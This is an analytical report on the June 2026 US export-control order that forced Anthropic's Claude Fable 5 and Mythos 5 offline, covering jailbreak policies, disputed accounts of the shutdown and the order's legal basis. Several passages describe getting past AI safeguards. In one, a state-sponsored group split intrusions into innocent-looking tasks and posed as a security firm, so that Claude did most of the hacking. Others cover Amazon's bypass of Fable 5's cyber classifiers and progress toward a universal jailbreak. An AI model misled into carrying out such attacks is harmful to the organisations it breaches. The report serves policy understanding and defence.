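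Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show, for an ASL-3 model, that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to stop them from adding meaningfully to anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would probably meet that requirement if it could fix a narrow jailbreak within days. In non-binding plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would first try to patch a new jailbreak. If a patch was not ready, it would strengthen the model's instructions and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. Version 3.1 had no threshold for hacking, so such a requirement would be unlikely to apply to a jailbreak that helped with hacking.

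OpenAI would have to review its safeguards, since a jailbreak is evidence that one of them has failed. But its advisory group aims for measures that are targeted and disrupt as little as possible. The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, and Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do. If several of those models would point out the same flaws without a jailbreak, withdrawing one model would achieve little.

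The written rules mostly favour fixing a narrow jailbreak while the model stays online. This supports the position Anthropic took in June, but the rules would not have settled the dispute. None of the frameworks graded jailbreaks by severity, and Anthropic published its draft severity scale only in July. The frameworks also left the assessment to the developer, so they gave no way to resolve a disagreement between a developer that thought a jailbreak minor and a cloud host or government that thought it serious.

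### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 May 2026, a month before the Fable 5 order, it published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a paper on what companies should do with information about dangers. The paper distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

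- **Information sharing** is a continuing and mostly voluntary exchange of findings, usually before anything has gone wrong.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law or an agreement requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, led by the developer and often done under time pressure.

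The Forum recommends that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and consult the companies that will have to report. If the definition is too broad, serious cases will get lost among trivial ones. Deadlines should leave time for analysis, since a company that must explain the cause of an incident within days may get it wrong. The Forum also advises institutions to name the people who will respond, write down the procedure and build on their existing teams for other emergencies, since a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to act on a report.

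Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks, and recipients may use the information only for the safety and security purposes it lists. The Forum warns that companies will share less if disclosing a finding exposes them to regulatory consequences. It prefers voluntary reporting for near-misses and minor incidents, which would seem to include a narrow jailbreak that had caused no harm.

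The companies stand to benefit from this advice, because narrow definitions mean fewer reports to regulators. Still, the point about candour is reasonable, and a month later a finding by one member led to a government order against another. The paper gives no guidance on when incident response should include switching a model off, who should then tell the customers, or how to settle a disagreement between two members over how serious a finding is.

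Outsiders had little way to judge how ready the companies were to respond. According to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI described formal incident plans, escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents for Google DeepMind.

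### Windsurf and OpenAI: commercial cut-offs

Anthropic's best-known cut-offs of 2025 were unrelated to dangerous capabilities. In early June, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice, although Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

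Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Windsurf looked for capacity from other suppliers and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, so Claude was still available through Windsurf but harder to get. Access depended on Windsurf's owner throughout. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and when the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf in July, it announced that the product had full access to Claude again.

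Wired reported on 1 August that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's own access to the Claude API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard industry practice, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

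That exception mattered because companies also learn about weaknesses in their models from rivals that test them. At the end of August, the two companies published results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. But OpenAI had no neutral body to ask where testing ended and product development began. Anthropic wrote the terms, decided that OpenAI had broken them and chose what access to leave open.

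### Chinese ownership and the espionage campaign

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies elsewhere that Chinese companies control. The rule covers any business more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic does not offer its products. It applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, whatever it uses Claude for.

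Anthropic justified the rule mainly on security grounds. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude in work for the military. It also feared that they would use Claude's answers to train competing models, which is a commercial concern as well as a strategic one. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so the decision is hard to explain by short-term profit alone.

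One objection to the rule is that it depends on who owns a company, not on what the company does, so a harmless business loses access along with a dangerous one and cannot regain it by behaving well. Anthropic answered that a company controlled by an authoritarian state may have no choice about how it behaves. Shunyu Yao, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn, gave Anthropic's statements about China as one reason for leaving. Chinese competitors saw an opening, and one of them, Zhipu, offered to help Claude's customers move to its models.

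Unlike the users' nationalities at issue in June 2026, a company's ownership is something that a developer can check, if laboriously, from public records.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points.

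The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test. Anthropic investigated the campaign for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers, and it disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November.

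This was more serious than the hypothetical narrow jailbreak, since attackers had used the method to break into real organisations. Yet Anthropic kept the model available to everyone else. That was probably reasonable, because it could tell the attackers' accounts from those of other customers, and closing them stopped the operation it had found. But this approach works only after the developer has noticed the misuse, and attackers can open new accounts. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic's report lacked the technical details other defenders would need to look for the same group, so outsiders had to take much of the account on trust.

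### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft based its September 2025 cut-off on its rule against customers using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, not on a security threat or a commercial dispute.

On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters relied on leaked documents and interviews with people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They described a system that had collected millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank and said much of the data was held in the Netherlands.

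In May, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm it did not name had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

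On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, published a message to employees with the review's first results. The review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry. Smith said the investigators had read Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's data, because the company had promised its customers privacy. He credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained from those records.

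A cloud platform that keeps its promise not to read customers' data may learn of a breach only from a leak. Microsoft had no review of prompts like the one customers must accept for Fable 5.

The Israeli military disputed the story in August, saying Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. After the cut-off, an Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would not harm the army's operations. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. The article in effect gave the unit several weeks' warning, and the recordings were apparently elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted.

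Employees in the group No Azure for Apartheid, which had campaigned against the contracts, welcomed the decision but objected that it affected only one unit and left most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military in place. Microsoft had fired several of the protesters in August after sit-ins at its headquarters, calling the protests serious breaches of its policies. Smith confirmed that the company would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

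People outside the review, including the employees, could check little of this. Smith's message gave the grounds for the decision, the kinds of records the investigators had used and the kinds of services Microsoft had stopped, but it did not name the unit, list the subscriptions or include the evidence. Covington & Burling was independent of the managers who had dealt with the Israeli military, but Microsoft had chosen the firm and controlled what was published. In November, Microsoft gave employees a new channel for reporting concerns about how customers use its technology, and promised to examine human rights more closely before signing sensitive contracts.

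## The launch and shutdown of Claude Fable 5, April to 12 June 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that it expected to stop attackers from using those abilities. Amazon researchers got past one of the safeguards within two days, and the US government forced the model offline a day after hearing of it. Anthropic and many security experts thought the finding was minor, while officials thought Anthropic was not taking it seriously enough.

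### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The April model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

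Attackers could use Mythos Preview as easily as defenders, so Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave defenders access first through Project Glasswing. Eleven other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined the project at its launch. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous answers. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

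The new model also gave Anthropic and the Trump administration a reason to talk. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 17 April.

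Relations worsened again over who could use Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China.

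The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the telecoms company's access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding gave officials a reason to use a measure they already had in mind, which would help explain how they issued the order in about a day. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo pointed out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the paper.

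### The case for releasing Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products that ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was for the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing and lacked Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anyone with a Claude subscription could now use Fable 5, and only those safeguards prevented them from using its Mythos-level hacking skills.

In its launch post, Anthropic explained why it thought its safeguards would hold. Safety classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable 5's answers. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and admitted that they would sometimes flag harmless requests, though its early data showed requests being rerouted in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

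Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. Outsiders in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, such as to plan a cyberattack, and tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. The AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

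Retaining traffic for 30 days let Anthropic look for attacks spread over many requests and study new jailbreaks. The company promised not to train models on the data. It doubted that it could rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

The tests were fairly good evidence that an attacker could not easily unlock all of Fable 5's hacking abilities. They were much weaker evidence about narrow jailbreaks, which Anthropic expected people to find and mostly considered tolerable. The plan therefore depended on Anthropic's judgement of which jailbreaks were tolerable, and the government had not agreed to accept that judgement.

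It is also unclear how far the government had approved the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they did not object. Two days later, Axios reported Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. In the same article, an administration official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. But Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility, and officials who had helped test the safeguards are unlikely to have been surprised by it.

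A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government before releasing them widely. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted that the order gave the government no means to stop a release. The new testing process was not due to start until 31 July, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cited several people who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

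### Amazon's warning on 11 June

Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but three days earlier their Fortune colleague Kahn (2026) had written that it was unclear when Amazon first did so.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for other reasons. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding, that the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, and that he did so the same day. The sources said he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

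Other reporters heard different versions. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*). *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays two more accounts. The Financial Times reported that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday, mainly about frontier models in general, while Wired reported that he called Bessent on Friday after failing to reach Amodei. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

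If Jassy did describe a problem common to all frontier models, the government went well beyond his warning by acting against one company. Amazon may not have been the only company to raise concerns. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has publicly named those companies or said what they had found.

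### The calls and the letter on 12 June

Anthropic has publicly confirmed that the government's letter arrived, and its public notices show when it began to suspend access. Nearly everything else about that Friday comes from unnamed people with an interest in defending one side. The main accounts are by Cai and Haslett and by Axios, which added a US official's version in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

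| Time (Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | Wiles, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others meet to discuss Fable 5 | Unnamed officials, to Cai and Haslett |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Amodei | Person close to Anthropic, to Cai and Haslett |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic source, to Axios |
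| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials | Person close to Anthropic, to Cai and Haslett |
| Afternoon | Over three calls, officials urge Amodei to withdraw Fable 5; he does not agree | Unnamed officials, to Cai and Haslett |
| 5:21 pm | Letter imposing export controls arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| Evening | Amodei calls Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the letter | US official, to Axios |
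| By 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a suspension notice | Anthropic's public notice |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

The two sides disagree most about whether Anthropic had a real chance to cooperate. A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that export controls were a last resort, after officials had spent hours begging the company to work with them. Someone close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the company got only a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

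Both accounts may be partly true. More than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the letter, so officials had time to set a short deadline and keep pressing Anthropic after it expired. An official also told Axios that the talks began early on Friday, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody asked for Amodei until noon, unless the earlier calls were with other staff. Officials said Anthropic told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false".

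The accounts agree more closely on what Amodei said. He argued that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than one that would remove all of Fable 5's safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A White House official said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. Amodei asked for more time and information, and at one point Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials who wanted the model shut down that afternoon probably saw little difference between asking for more time and refusing to act.

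The letter came from Lutnick, whose department administers export controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. The letter gave no details, so Anthropic had to defend its model without knowing for certain what the accusation was. By its own account, it had only verbal evidence of a jailbreak and a report that it believed lay behind the order.

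### Why Americans lost access too

US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Any foreign user it missed could have put the company in breach, and Herrera and Nolan report that Lutnick's letter warned of criminal and civil penalties.

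Asking users to declare their citizenship would have taken time to set up, and some would have lied. Even Mythos 5, which went only to vetted organisations, was hard to exempt, because Anthropic did not necessarily know the nationality of every employee who used it.

The order also restricted users instead of addressing the flaw, so even if Anthropic had repaired the safeguard that same evening, it would still have had to keep foreign nationals out until the government lifted the controls. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times (in an article carried by The Irish Times) that export controls were poorly suited to the purpose because they shut out allied governments that needed the models for cyberdefence. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), objected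 that the order even stopped British and Canadian staff at Anthropic from doing research.

The government may have wanted the models offline for everyone, whereas these objections assume it was trying to keep out foreigners. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick and said the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported much the same exchange, citing people familiar with the call. Anthropic made the formal decision to withdraw the models from everyone, but if these reports are right, the government had already chosen that result and used a ban on foreigners because export controls were the power available to it.

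### The report of Chinese access

On 13 June the news site Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had learned of it. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

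Later accounts went further than Albergotti's report. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti had reported only access to Mythos, which selected organisations had been using since April. That access would not have required a jailbreak of Fable 5.

According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later confirmed that the Semafor story had confused the June order with a brief incident some weeks earlier. That incident could well be the dispute over the South Korean telecoms company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also mentions a leak in April, when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model.

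Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk" that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks as Fable 5 ban spirals*. In citing that risk, he did not allege that anyone in China had used Fable 5, and no public evidence shows that anyone had.

### How serious was the finding?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, publicly defended the order on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5's users and the hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Amodei refused, saying it was not serious. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious, and he found Amodei's response bewildering because, he said, Anthropic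 had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

There is a good argument for the suspension even if the Amazon researchers obtained nothing dangerous. They found a gap in the safeguards within two days, and a patient attacker might have taken the same approach further. The AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Officials could not know in an afternoon how far the gap went, and pausing the model after three days on sale was less disruptive than waiting until thousands of companies relied on it. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, officials should judge a model by what it could do if its safeguards failed completely, and one harmless demonstration is weak evidence that it is safe.

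Sacks spoke on the record but did not say he had taken part in the calls he described. He presented his post as his belief after conversations with people inside and outside government. Other officials made stronger claims anonymously. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Neither Anthropic's account of Amazon's report nor the outside expert's review supports this, and the government has published no evidence for it.

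Anthropic said the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It later explained that the bypass worked only on requests that were probably harmless but blocked as a safety margin. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

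However, Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the identification of vulnerabilities, and the company did not describe the exploit code until 30 June. Exploit code sounds more alarming than a list of flaws, but security researchers routinely write it to prove that a flaw is real.

#### The same tasks on other models

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report to show that Fable 5 had given the researchers no special help. It tested models from OpenAI, as well as Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

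| Task | Models that matched Fable 5, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying the same vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and many others weaker than Fable 5 |
| Showing how to exploit the one vulnerability | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

If these results are right, an attacker who wanted this particular help did not need Fable 5. The exploit code looks especially unremarkable because the table includes Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Most of the models in the table also stayed on sale after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

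But Anthropic had an interest in the result. It chose the models and judged the answers, and its post did not include the prompts, the number of attempts or the full list of models it tried on the first task. Some of the vulnerabilities were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them, which would make them easier to find than new ones.

The test also could not resolve the government's main worry, because it did not examine what the same bypass might have got from Fable 5 on harder problems. It only compared what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 with what other models could produce. Mowshowitz proposed a better experiment, using real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. It would check whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 did any better than people using the weaker models. If not,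 Sacks's argument would lose most of its force. Anthropic's post does not describe such a test.

#### The security researchers' protest

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on cybersecurity, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the order was out of proportion to the research, and she did not think the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. She thought the model had given them the kind of help with repairing software that defenders most need from it. She told Axios that defenders could not keep up with attackers without such help.

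Anthropic did call the method a bypass, and its safeguards were supposed to block what the researchers obtained, so Moussouris probably goes too far on that point. She may still be right that the safeguards blocked too much. According to Kahn, she also wrote that the weakness could not meaningfully be fixed and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic has since trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

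Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, including people at Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos. SC Media reported that they accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were "uniquely good". Other models already did such work, and the signatories thought it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that they called Fable 5's safeguards so oversensitive that security workers joked about them on launch day.

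The signatories knew from their own work what other models could do, so the letter is useful support for Anthropic's comparison. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's report, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic had also marketed Mythos 5 at launch as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, which is in tension with the signatories' claim that Mythos-class models were not unique.

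Officials did not answer Moussouris's technical points. One source told Axios that the administration considered Moussouris, whom Anthropic had enlisted as an expert, a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

Mowshowitz agreed with her that the finding was trivial, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked. He argued that the White House needs to be able to get a model offline quickly in an emergency and deserves some deference when it says there is one, and that a company that disagrees can make its case while the model is off. Anthropic would have lost some revenue and annoyed its customers, but it would have had a better chance of keeping Mythos 5 running for the defenders in Project Glasswing. They lost access to it under the same order, although the finding concerned only Fable 5's safeguards.

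## The export-control letter and who could review it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a private letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He did not order the company to switch the models off, but the requirement in practice forced it to withdraw both. He sent the letter without public consultation or formal review by other departments. Several legal commentators doubted that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The government lifted the requirement 18 days after imposing it, before any court had ruled on it.

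### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through public lists of the goods, software and technology that need a licence. BIS can bypass the lists by sending an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one.

1. BIS concludes that certain exports carry a risk named in its regulations, such as use by a hostile country's military intelligence service.
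2. It writes to the company. It does not have to publish the letter, propose a rule or invite comments first.
3. The company needs a licence from the moment it receives the letter, and risks civil and criminal penalties if it exports without one.
4. The company either stops exporting or applies for a licence.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS changes or withdraws it.

BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters restricted sales to particular customers, and public restrictions often followed. The June letter instead covered every foreign person.

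Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions that now needed a licence: sending either model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also did not mention cybersecurity, as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* pointed out, although officials had spent that afternoon arguing with Anthropic about a jailbreak.

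Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences through a BIS website. But under the regulation Lutnick cited, BIS refuses applications by default. The applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user involved, and Anthropic would have had no such information about an ordinary subscriber in Toronto.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The first provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act requires the President to run an ongoing process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Those departments must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would slow its development in the United States, and whether they would stop it from spreading. They must also give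 the public notice and a chance to comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls exports of these technologies, and may do so by informing a person that a licence is necessary.

The act therefore clearly allows control by letter, but only for technology that has been through the process. Fable 5 probably had not been through it, as it had launched only three days earlier. The government might answer that it had already identified a broader category of AI, but Lutnick would then have had to say which one.

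The second provision is section 744.22 of the export regulations, set out in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It grew out of a 2021 BIS rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, and is meant to keep American products away from the military intelligence services of certain countries. The regulation names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and also covers a few countries under heavier restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. Russia's GRU is a typical example of a restricted user. BIS can send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a user or support its work.

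*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, called this an odd basis for the order. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick restricted all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons. He also did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable or Mythos would serve. The law firm Mayer Brown was somewhat more sympathetic in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Its lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for turning that worry into a worldwide licence requirement.

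A practical argument for the wider ban is that a ban on Russian customers alone would be easy to evade. A Russian intelligence officer can sign up under a false name from a third country, and the regulation covers such users wherever they are. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service, and BIS's power under this section extends only to "specific exports".

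Each of the two provisions has a weakness that the other does not fix. The first could support a broad control, but it requires a process that Commerce apparently did not follow. Commerce could skip that process under the second, but that provision was written to target a few hostile intelligence services.

### A Canadian in Boston

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to find the errors in a program and gets back a corrected version. If the exchange "released" something controlled, Anthropic made an export to Canada. The rule would not apply if the engineer had a green card.

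| What Anthropic might provide | Does the engineer get it? | Would providing it be a deemed export? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | No | Probably, if they are controlled |
| Source code, the program as people write it | No | Yes, if it is controlled |
| Object code, the form a computer runs | No | No |
| Use of the running model | Yes | Disputed |
| The model's answer | Yes | Only if the answer itself is controlled technology |

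Export-control law applies most clearly to a model's weights, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The weights are the technology itself, but they stay on the provider's machines when someone uses Fable, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly. The government therefore had its strongest legal case for excluding these employees, but Rozenshtein thought excluding them might be the most counterproductive, since some of them could have been needed to fix the safeguards.

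In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Pillsbury, another law firm, said this left companies to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. The rule was therefore still formally in place when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not use it.

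According to Mayer Brown, Commerce treated an AI model as controlled technology in its own right for the first time. The export regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, when no one could have meant a system like Fable.

Even if the model is controlled technology, the rule applies only if Anthropic released it to the engineer. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it did not. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not a release, and a brief look at an item may not be one either. The engineer sees some corrected code but learns nothing about Fable's weights, design or source code.

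BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Anthropic could therefore give the engineer a complete controlled program in object code without making a deemed export. It would be strange if letting the engineer query a program on someone else's computer were a deemed export when handing over the program itself is not.

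BIS had also concluded, in advisory opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as it transfers no technology or source code. BIS could change its position, but Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website at the end of June.

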